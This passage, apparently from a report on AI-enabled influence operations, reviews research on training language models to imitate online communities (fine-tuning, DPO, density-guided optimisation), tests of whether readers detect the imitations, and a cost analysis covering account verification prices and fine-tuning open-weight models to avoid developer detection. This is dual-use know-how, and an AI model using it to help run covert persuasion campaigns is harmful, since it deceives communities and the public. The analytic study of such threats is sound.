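The models' answers to the eating-disorder questionnaire fit what the communities post. On a 0-to-100 scale of concern about weight, the model for the community that promoted eating disorders scored 45, and the model for the community critical of such content scored 13.3. No community members took the questionnaire, so nobody knows whether their scores would match the models'.

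### Recognisable but not realistic

A classifier can assign a model's tweets to the right community even when they caricature its members. If a model mentions ketones in every tweet, a classifier will easily assign the tweets to a keto community, although real members also complain about work and share recipes.

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off of this kind in *RedditPersona*. They collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about city life and well-being, and sorted the users into communities in five ways, including by subreddit and by how similar their comments were in meaning. For each way of sorting, they fine-tuned a small model on the ten largest communities and told it which community to write for.

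Fine-tuning brought the emotional tone of the output much closer to that of real comments. Of the five versions, the one trained on subreddits produced the most recognisable but least natural text. A classifier scored 0.26 at telling its ten communities apart, compared with about 0.10 by chance, but the text scored only 0.08 for overall similarity to real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Text from the version that grouped users by meaning was harder to recognise (0.13) but more similar to real text (0.21). All these scores are low, and a larger model might do better on both measures, but they are a reason not to treat Chu and colleagues' classifier result as a measure of realism.

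Fine-tuning can make written descriptions of users unnecessary. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) compared written biographies of social media users with their real comment histories. After fine-tuning, the biographies added nothing, because the model could infer what it needed from the comments.

### Learning from preferences

Ordinary fine-tuning treats every post in the training set as an equally good example, so a comment that members ignored counts as much as one they loved unless someone filters the data first. Preference optimisation avoids this by training the model on comparisons between replies.

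Kumar and colleagues first fine-tuned two versions of a model on popular Reddit comments, one with the subreddit's name in front of each question and one without. In four of five subject areas, GPT-4 preferred the answers from the version with the name only 50% to 52% of the time, so the model had learned little from it. After preference optimisation, the version with the name won 55% to 62% of comparisons against one without it. Giving the model the name of the wrong subreddit made its answers worse. The name helped less when the question itself made the subreddit easy to guess.

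Their training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to earlier methods because it doesn't need a separate model to score replies. The earlier methods first trained such a model to give each reply a score, or reward, and then used trial and error to train the language model to earn high rewards.

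It starts from a common assumption about choices: the larger the difference between the rewards of two replies, the more likely people are to choose the one with the higher reward. If *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the rewards, the probability that people choose the first reply is

σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. As the first reply's advantage grows, the probability approaches 1.

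Training should raise the reward without changing the model beyond recognition, so researchers penalise it for moving away from a fixed copy of itself, the reference model. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives reply *y* to post *x*, and let *p*₀(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty,

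*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)] + a term that depends only on *x*.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for both replies to a post, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, that contains only the two models' probabilities:

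loss = −log σ( β log [*p*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [*p*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *y*₊ is the preferred reply and *y*₋ is the other one, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the expression inside σ becomes log 4, σ becomes 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the greatest influence on its next adjustment.

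### Inferring preferences from what a community accepts

DPO requires data on which reply people preferred. Many communities have no record like Reddit's votes, and asking outsiders to judge posts from an eating-disorder support group could be inaccurate and unethical. For such cases, Gerard and Volkova propose density-guided response optimisation (DGRO). It is based on the idea that a community's replies to similar posts tend to resemble one another, so a new reply that resembles them is probably more acceptable than one that doesn't.

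Researchers measure the resemblance between texts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, so a program can calculate the distance between any two texts.

When a new post comes in, DGRO finds its nearest neighbours, the earlier posts whose embeddings lie closest to its own. Gerard and Volkova used 150. It then collects the accepted replies to those posts and checks how crowded the space around each candidate reply is. This is kernel density estimation:

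density(*y*) ∝ (1/*n*) Σ exp(−*d*ⱼ² / 2*h*²)

The sum runs over all *n* accepted replies, and *d*ⱼ is the distance from the candidate to accepted reply *j*. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and proportionality is enough to rank candidates. A reply very close to the candidate contributes almost 1, and the contribution falls to almost nothing as distance grows. The kernel width *h* determines how quickly it falls.

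Suppose someone in a baking forum asks why their bread came out dense. For simplicity, imagine that each embedding is a single number, that three accepted replies to similar questions have embeddings of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that *h* is 1. One candidate reply, with an embedding of 0.5, suggests letting the dough rise longer. Another, with an embedding of 3, recommends a brand of icing.

- The candidate at 0.5 gets contributions of about 0.88, 1 and 0.88, which average 0.92.
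- The candidate at 3 gets contributions of about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.14, which average 0.06.

DGRO marks the advice about rising as the preferred reply and the advice about icing as the rejected one. The pair can then go into the DPO loss as if members had voted on it, although no member has seen either reply.

The neighbours matter because a reply can suit a forum without suiting the question. In a baking forum, for example, advice about icing might suit a post about birthday cakes but not many others. When Gerard and Volkova instead compared candidates with a random sample of replies from the whole subreddit, accuracy fell in all seven subreddits they tested.

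The method measures how typical a reply is of the community, not how good it is. If most members wrongly believe that dense bread needs more flour, a reply repeating the mistake will score well, and an expert's correction may score badly.

### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova first tested DGRO's central assumption on Reddit, where they could compare density with real votes. In pairs of replies to the same post, they checked whether the reply with higher density was also more popular. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The supervised model in the table was trained on people's recorded preferences.

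| Subreddit | Density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

Density clearly contains some information about what members like, but how much varies a lot by subreddit. It nearly matched the supervised model in r/askhistorians but was not much better than guessing in r/askculinary. Overall, it did better on pairs where one reply had many times more votes than the other. It needed only 50 to 1,450 training pairs, depending on the subreddit, to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

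The reference set included both popular and less popular replies, so this test shows only that typical replies tend to receive more votes. Whether density can separate accepted posts from those that moderators would remove remains untested here.

### Win rates and what they compare

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to communities without labelled preferences: eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte that document a conflict. They compared the DGRO-trained model with three other versions of the same model: one without adaptation, one with example posts in its prompt, and one fine-tuned on the community's text. Three language models judged which reply was more relevant and authentic. The table shows how often they chose the DGRO-trained model's reply.

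| Community | Against no adaptation | Against example posts | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

DGRO performed best in every comparison, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was modest. Most of the improvement over the unadapted model seems to come from training on the community's text, and a smaller part from using density to choose between replies.

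For the Reddit community, the paper's table puts DGRO's win rate against fine-tuning at 53.8%, but its text gives 58.8%. The text also reports strong statistical significance (*p* < 0.001), which fits 58.8% better, because the table's margin of error of 3.1 points would put 53.8% only just above an even split. DGRO wins more than half of the comparisons either way, but its margin over 50% could be 3.8 or 8.8 points.

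The paper is also inconsistent about what the judges compared. According to the methods section, they compared a model's reply with a real member's, but according to the caption of the results table, they compared two models' replies and saw real ones only as context. The table's column headings fit the caption. The distinction matters because winning half the time would be a remarkable result against real members but only a tie against another model.

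Chu and colleagues' 248 wins out of 300 have the same limit, because their annotator had no option to say that neither tweet sounded right. Neither headline result therefore shows that readers would mistake the output for members' posts. Independent tests address that question more directly.

The evidence from human evaluators for DGRO's results is also limited. Gerard and Volkova state in their abstract that human annotators and domain experts preferred DGRO's responses. They report that the judges' choices matched the majority of three experts on 78% of 200 examples, but not how often the experts themselves chose DGRO. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, which is understandable when they are judging whether a post feels authentic.

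Like Kumar and colleagues, neither team compared a trained model with a much stronger model given a good prompt. Gerard and Volkova built every version on Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and Chu and colleagues prompted Llama-3.

DGRO can also fail completely when none of the candidate replies is close to anything the community has accepted, because it still has to rank one above another. In one example, a member wrote about buying semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own versions. One candidate reply came from a supposed pharmacist asking whether there was a shortage, and the other was a definition of the keto diet. DGRO ranked the definition higher. Training on such pairs teaches the model nothing useful about the community.

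### The researchers' warnings about misuse

Gerard and Volkova warn that DGRO has no way to correct a community's prejudices or false beliefs, so someone would have to filter the training data or restrict the model's output. They recommend keeping human supervision for communities that are small, polarised, changing quickly or governed by harmful norms. Responsible users would therefore not apply DGRO without human supervision to many of the political communities that influence operations target.

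They also warn that people could manipulate the training signal through coordinated votes and engagement. If an operator used fake accounts to promote one kind of reply, a model later trained on the forum might treat that kind of reply as normal. An influence operation could thus distort a community's own model without training one itself.

*Community-Cross-Instruct* advises using such models for research in controlled settings. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors could use their method to extract harmful content from social media and produce more of it. They say in their ethics statement that they will therefore release their code only to researchers who make an open request and have a legitimate purpose. Yet their paper's first footnote lists both the data and code as available and links to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The paper does not make clear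 which of these conflicting policies applied.

Restricting the code would offer limited protection because the paper describes the procedure in detail, including all 20 instructions. Much of the procedure consists of pairing tweets with requests for a tweet. Ghaffari and colleagues have since released software that covers the whole process for Reddit, from collecting comments to training and testing the models.

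## How close the imitation comes

Developers of these training methods mostly compared one version of a model with another. Results of tests against real communities vary with the kind of authenticity measured. A one-sentence prompt is often enough to make a model take a well-known political group's side. Models are worse at predicting what members will like or how they will react to a particular story. The models' wording also differs measurably from the members', though ordinary readers often miss the difference.

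### Taking a community's side

A model that gives a community's usual reaction to a famous event may only be repeating what it read about that event in training. To rule this out, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, first made models forget the event. They studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram and conservative and liberal Twitter users during the 2024 US election. The Telegram data was about 97,000 posts from the first months of the 2022 invasion. The forgotten events were the massacre of civilians in Bucha, the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol, and the debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

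The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers adapted small open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to each community. They used either a role prompt, such as "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective", or fine-tuning on posts from before the event.
2. They suppressed the models' knowledge of the event. To do this, they compared a model's internal activity on 100 texts about the event with its activity on 100 texts about similar events. They then almost switched off the attention heads, components that carry information between words, that responded most to the difference.
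3. They checked that the knowledge had gone. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%. When the researchers asked what had happened in Bucha, one model described an Austrian town and its castle.
4. They gave the models vague reports of the event, such as a claim in Western media that Russian troops had committed crimes in a Ukrainian town, and sorted the replies by stance. For the Russian bloggers on Bucha, the options were that someone had staged the event, that no official proof existed, or neither.

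The researchers then compared the mix of stances in the models' replies with the mix in the community's real posts. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no stances in common.

| Event and community | Role prompt | Fine-tuning | Model of the opposing community | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucha, Russian bloggers | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
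| Bucha, Ukrainian bloggers | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Mariupol, Russian bloggers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Mariupol, Ukrainian bloggers | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Debate, conservatives | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Debate, liberals | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The role prompt did about as well as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was ahead in five of the six cases, but never by more than 0.04, about as much as scores varied between runs. Neither method reproduced the community exactly. If a community split 50–50 between two stances and the model split 85–15, the score would be about 0.1.

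The adapted models were also more consistent. The researchers collected five replies to each prompt and calculated their entropy, which is 0 if all five take the same stance and rises as they spread across more stances. Four replies that share a stance and one that differs would give 0.72. For the Ukrainian bloggers on Bucha, the average was 0.69 with a role prompt, 0.65 with fine-tuning and 1.57 without adaptation.

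This is good evidence that models can match a community's attitudes, even about events missing from their training data, but it doesn't show whether they can match its style. The role prompt made the task easier by stating which side to take. All four communities belong to large, widely discussed political camps, and a small forum's outlook may be much harder to sum up in a sentence.

### Predicting reactions and preferences

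Wen and colleagues set models the more specific task of predicting how a particular subreddit would react to a particular news story. They took 2,194 posts from 207 subreddits, all linking to news about COVID-19 in 2020, and collected up to five of the most upvoted comments on each, 9,947 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated comments from the article alone, from the article and the subreddit's name, or from both plus the subreddit's description and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, and the researchers classed each tone as positive, negative or neutral.

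Adding the name barely changed how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's attitude matched the community's (63% without it, 62% with it). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure rose from 59% to 63%. Neither model had much room to improve. Even the attitude of the most upvoted real comment would have matched only 68% of the time, presumably because members disagree with one another.

Tone had more room for improvement, but the subreddit's name did not reliably help there either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the match in tone improved in 79 subreddits and got worse in 85. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved in 95 and got worse in 75.

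A model can match a community's overall rate of sarcasm but often be sarcastic about the wrong posts. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when it saw only the article. The longest prompt lowered the model's rate to 22%, but its tone then matched that of the real comments on fewer posts.

This test covers attitudes and part of style, because tone belongs to both. It concerns one subject in one year, and Wen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models.

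Models are also better at recognizing what a community talks about than at predicting what it likes. Lin and Wei's best model picked a community's preferred reply only 40% of the time. They also tested whether models could identify the community behind a set of replies, and GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when given each reply's popularity. Without the popularity data it still reached 92% of that score, so it was probably relying mostly on the subject matter.

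Lin and Wei's test also included a writing task, in which other language models judged which model's post suited the community better. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly ahead, although it had picked the preferred reply only 32% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. A limit on answer length may have lowered that score, because the model reasons at length before answering. The writing scores only rank models against one another, so they don't show whether any of them sounded like a member of the community.

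*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise comments that a community values. Its dataset contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% by score in their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so guessing would give 0.5.

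The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when given the subreddit's description and the preceding comment. Two fine-tuned models with only 4 billion parameters reached 0.70 and 0.71 with the same information. ModernBERT, a model suited to classifying text, reached 0.74 when the researchers trained a separate copy for each subreddit.

With the simplest prompts, the chat models failed to identify more than 80% of the valued comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often labeled short, witty or profane comments low-effort and failed to recognize the in-jokes of gaming forums. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it overrated comments that merely sounded authoritative.

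*VASTU* mainly tests attitudes, but it comes closer than the others to measuring acceptance, because votes show what members approve of. However, people, not models, wrote the comments, and a model that can recognise comments members like can't necessarily write them. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and their scores depend partly on when they were posted.

### Writing like a member

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with a classifier. They had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to messages on X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics, in the style of particular users or, on Bluesky, groups of similar users. They then trained the classifier on equal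 numbers of real and generated replies. If it had been unable to tell them apart, it would have been right 50% of the time.

When the prompt included a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning on top of this tended to make models trained as chat assistants harder to detect, but it made some others easier to detect. Even when the researchers picked the most human-looking of 20 attempts, accuracy mostly stayed between 70% and 80%.

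Emotion was the most persistent difference between the models' writing and people's. The models copied post length and hashtag use better than hostility or enthusiasm. Pagan and colleagues also found that the more human-looking replies were less similar in meaning to the user's actual reply. They see this as a trade-off between style and meaning, but a reply that differs from the user's may still be realistic, since people can answer the same message in many ways.

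This is a strict test of whether a model sounds like the people it imitates, because the classifier had seen many labelled examples from the same model. Ordinary readers don't have that advantage, and neither do AI-text detectors faced with text from an unknown source. The classifier's success shows that there are differences, but people on r/politics might not notice them.

In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), fine-tuned models came closer to human replies on X than prompted ones did, but the output of both differed systematically from human writing. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 impersonated partisan Reddit users from 2016. The generated comments looked real to the researchers, but an analysis of embeddings distinguished them from real ones. The model also produced agreement more easily than dissent.

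### Whether readers can tell

People are worse than classifiers at telling imitations from real discussions. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions about everyday subjects such as food, health and sport. One discussion in each pair was real, and a model had written the other to match its structure and comment lengths. The prompt told the model to behave like Reddit users but gave no examples or personas. Participants knew that one discussion was artificial and had to pick the human one.

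Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate individual users. Their 360 participants read some of a user's earlier posts, then chose between the user's real reply and the model's. The researchers tested three versions. They fine-tuned the first on real replies and trained the other two further, rewarding one for matching the content of the user's reply and the other for writing replies that a judge model could not distinguish from the user's.

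The table shows how often readers picked the human text on Reddit. Guessing would give 50%.

| Study | Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bouleimen and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted | 66% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, prompted | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, rewarded for matching content | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, rewarded for being indistinguishable | 50% |

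The last two results have margins of error of about five points, so they are no better than guessing. A small model can therefore write short replies that outsiders cannot tell from a real user's, even when they are looking for a fake. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as support for broad trends rather than conclusive evidence, especially on Reddit, where participants found the task harder.

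Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had recognized the models. The most successful participants mostly mentioned style, such as text that was too formal or polite. Some also noticed that the supposed users agreed with one another too much.

Readers who see one post at a time tend to assume that a person wrote it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of model-altered posts. They could also answer "don't know". Excluding those answers, they were right about altered posts half the time. The altered posts began as human writing, which probably made the model's part harder to spot.

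People did no better with news. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about articles written by journalists or by one of six models, and they could not reliably tell the human articles from the model ones. But news has a standard style that is common in models' training data, so this is weak evidence of how well models can imitate the voice of a particular forum.

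In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on discussions from 16 subreddits, most of them political or devoted to conspiracy theories and public figures. Readers rated the model's replies as slightly more credible than real ones, at 3.87 against 3.71 out of 5. This is the most striking claim about imitating communities, but it has the weakest evidence. Only 16 people judged the replies, which responded to ten comments, and the paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the researchers trained the model.

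All these studies test whether text sounds human, or sounds like a particular user, to people who mostly have no connection with the community. Regular members might notice a misused in-joke that an outsider would miss, or they might miss it too because they would not be looking for a fake.

Few studies test a model's imitations on the people whose writing it imitates, and those studies are small. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), 19 X users rated tweets that models had written in their style. The researchers excluded seven for failing to recognise at least one of two real tweets they had written. The other 12 knew the model-written tweets were artificial, so their ratings measure how well the tweets fitted them, not whether the tweets would have fooled them.

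None of these studies measures whether a community's members accept a model's posts, which would require members to see the posts in their own forum. A University of Zurich team posted model-written comments in a real subreddit without telling its members, but it was studying persuasion.

### Why the results differ

This is partly because stance is simpler than style. Gerard and colleagues sorted replies into three to seven stances per community, while Wen and colleagues sorted tones into 141 groups. A prompt can also state a stance outright, but a community's style is made up of many small habits that even its members might struggle to describe.

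How close the imitation seems also depends on whether a study judges single posts, overall patterns or reactions to particular events. Overall patterns are easier to match because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A single post only has to be plausible, and many different posts would be. Predicting the reaction to a particular story is harder, since the model has to capture what the community would find funny or infuriating about it. Bouleimen and colleagues found that readers did not get steadily better at spotting a model as discussions got longer.

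These differences help explain why fine-tuning seems valuable in some studies and pointless in others. It adds little when a prompt can name the community and sum up its position, as with pro-Russian bloggers. It helps more when the relevant knowledge is hard to put into words, such as what kind of comments a gaming forum enjoys. It probably also helps with unnamed communities like those Chu and colleagues studied. The training objective also matters. In Wang and colleagues' Reddit test, readers could still pick out replies from the model trained only to predict users' words, but not replies from the versions trained further.

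Newer models do not necessarily imitate people better. In an earlier experiment that Bouleimen and colleagues describe, readers identified GPT-3's discussions 59% of the time, a lower rate than for GPT-4o. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because paid workers, rather than real Reddit users, wrote the human discussions in the earlier experiment.

One likely reason is that developers train chat models to be helpful and polite. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's imitations of users were wordy and full of hedges, like an assistant's answers. Pagan and colleagues found that models without this training usually wrote more convincing replies than chat models. They also found that a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones.

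These results come from models given fairly simple instructions, and developers have since released stronger models than those tested. A current model with a carefully written prompt and good examples might do much better. No study here had a community's own members compare such a model's posts with those of a model fine-tuned on their forum, though that comparison would best show what fine-tuning adds.

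## What imitation saves an operator

An operator has little reason to pay for closer imitation unless it makes a campaign cheaper or more effective. A campaign has at least five kinds of cost, and closer imitation affects some much more than others, so whether it makes the campaign cheaper depends on how the spending is divided among them.

| Cost | What the operator pays for | What a better voice could change |
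|---|---|---|
| Writing | Wages, or computing for a model | Very little, since any model produces drafts for almost nothing |
| Review | People who check, edit and reject drafts | Fewer rejected drafts and less editing |
| Accounts | Phone verification or ready-made accounts | Perhaps how long accounts last, but not their price |
| Distribution | Advertisements, fake likes, time spent building an audience | Perhaps more free sharing by real members |
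| Exposure | Replacing accounts and websites after someone finds them | Fewer mistakes that give an operation away |

### Musser's model of writing costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the costs of writing and review for short social media posts. The prices date from the months after GPT-4's release and are now history, but the reasoning still applies. It uses five main variables:

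- *w*, a writer's hourly wage: $1.41 to $9.53, based on reporting about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a similar Russian outfit.
- *L*, the number of posts a person writes per hour: 5 to 25, from the same kind of reporting.
- α, how many times faster a person can produce and review a draft with a model than write a post: 2 to 10. Musser took this range from studies of programmers, because nobody had measured it for propagandists.
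- *p*, the usable share, meaning the proportion of drafts that an operator could post after light editing at most.
- *c*, the computing cost of one draft: $0.0006 to $0.024.

A post by a human writer costs *w*/*L*, or $0.44 on average across these ranges. With a model, the operator pays for computing and review on every draft, including the rejected ones. Getting one usable post takes 1/*p* drafts on average, so

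cost per usable post = (*w*/(α*L*) + *c*) / *p*.

Computing costs so little compared with labour that a model saves money roughly when α is greater than 1/*p*. If reviewing is six times as fast as writing, the model saves money once more than one draft in six is usable. Allowing for uncertainty in all the variables, Musser put the break-even point at about 25% usable drafts, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%.

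The usable share matters most here because the whole cost of drafting and review is divided by it, and because community-style alignment would improve it more directly than the other variables. Closer imitation saves the most when a plainly prompted model produces few usable drafts, since the same increase saves less as the share rises. Going from 25% to 50% cuts the number of drafts per post from four to two, while going from 75% to 100% cuts it only from 1.33 to one.

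For a campaign of 10 million tweets, Musser estimated that a model 75% of whose output is usable would save about $3 million compared with human writers, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Any model that reliable would produce this saving, whether or not it sounds like a particular community.

Musser also considered a scenario in which an operator spends $600 to fine-tune an open-weight model so that 85% of its outputs are usable, the same share as for a hosted model. If the hosted model's developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting misuse in each output, fine-tuning becomes cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Because the two models are equally reliable, the whole saving comes from avoiding interruptions by the developer. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million made sense only above about 410 million posts.

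### What has changed since 2023

Generating text has become much cheaper. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) in early 2023. GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many tests, was about 15 times cheaper. At Musser's estimate of 40 tokens per post, the text for 100,000 posts would have cost about $480 with GPT-4 and $32 with GPT-4.1.

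Puri used campaigns of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts as a benchmark because a network of automated accounts posted that many times about Brexit. A simulation showed that consumer hardware could generate that much text with a small open-weight model, although Puri does not consider it fully proven that such models write well enough. Either way, the fall in price adds little to the case for adapting a model, since computing was already a minor cost.

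Operators still pay people to post. Organisers offered an undercover BBC reporter in Moldova about $170 a month to post on TikTok and Facebook before the 2025 election, according to Radio Moldova. They also taught recruits to use ChatGPT. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) links the 90 accounts that the BBC identified to an operation that began in autumn 2024. If 90 recruits each earned that wage, the monthly bill would be about $15,300. Since ChatGPT could write the posts, much of that money presumably bought the recruits' time and willingness to post.

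### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real Russian influence operation that began using a language model partway through. Its site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. The site surrounded its fabricated stories, such as one about Volodymyr Zelenskyy buying yachts, with a steady supply of other outlets' news.

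Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The copied wording disappeared that day, and one new article included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found three things:

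- Volume: daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. For the comparison, the researchers focused on the site's busier period before the switch, because a two-month lull just beforehand would have exaggerated the increase.
- Range: the researchers used a statistical model to identify 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article's mix of topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this shows that a typical article mixed more topics, which is not the same as the site covering more subjects. A separate classifier found much more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.
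- Persuasiveness: 880 American adults took part in a survey experiment with ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

Wack and colleagues had no information about costs, so their results do not show how much money the model saved. The model replaced copying, which was already almost free, but it let the operators take a story from almost any source and give it the slant they wanted. It also scored articles for importance, which probably helped the operators choose stories faster. The researchers could not rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time.

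Notes that the model left in some DC Weekly articles show that the operators asked for the slant in their prompts. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump. DC Weekly is therefore evidence of what a prompted model can do for an operator, but it offers no comparison with a model trained on the target readers' own writing.

### The price of accounts and attention

To open an account on most platforms, a user must enter a code that the platform sends to a phone number. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) presents an index, built by researchers at Cambridge, of the daily prices of this access for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

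The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for verifying an account in the year to July 2025. The price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States. It was higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93), where SIM cards are expensive and rules require photo ID. Worldwide averages were about $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

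A successful verification can cost more than the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers paid the average US price for every attempt, including failures, a successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and $0.29 from the second.

Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers suspect that influence operations caused the increases, because users of these apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so operators need local numbers. They found no such increase on Facebook or Instagram.

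Better writing does not lower any of these prices, though it might help accounts survive. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement for test posts and checked five weeks later whether the accounts that delivered it still existed. Platforms had removed 50.4% of them on average, up from about 13% in 2024. The rate ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. The researchers conclude that operators now have to spend more for the same impact. But most of these accounts existed to deliver likes and comments in bulk, so a carefully maintained persona might last longer.

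Some campaigns may not need fake accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a system writes a different message for each of many real volunteers, based on their background and earlier posts. The volunteers supply the accounts and the audience, and extra messages cost almost nothing once the system exists. The model would have to imitate each volunteer's style, since their friends might notice a change.

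Fake attention costs far less than real attention. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could have bought about 156,000 fake views on X for €10. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers advertised on Meta's platforms for people to talk to a political chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about $0.05 paid for the model and the other 99% for finding someone willing to talk. The chatbot was openly advertised, so these figures don't transfer directly to covert accounts, but they show that text can be a very small part of the budget.

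Imitating a community's voice could save an operator money if it persuaded real users to spread a message for free. In an analysis for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, the security company Cyabra reports that newer fake accounts comment under influencers' and journalists' posts in a matching tone, so the audiences of those posts see the comments without paid amplification. Cyabra sells detection services and did not estimate the saving.

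### A worked example

The following example shows how the costs combine, using invented figures except for the amount of computing. Suppose an operator wants 10,000 posts for one community. Human writers charge $0.50 per post. Reviewing a model's draft takes a sixth as long as writing a post and costs $0.083. Half of a prompted model's drafts are usable, compared with three quarters of a fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning takes 12 chip-hours at $3 each, the same number of chip-hours as Chu and colleagues used. The operator also needs 500 accounts at $1 each.

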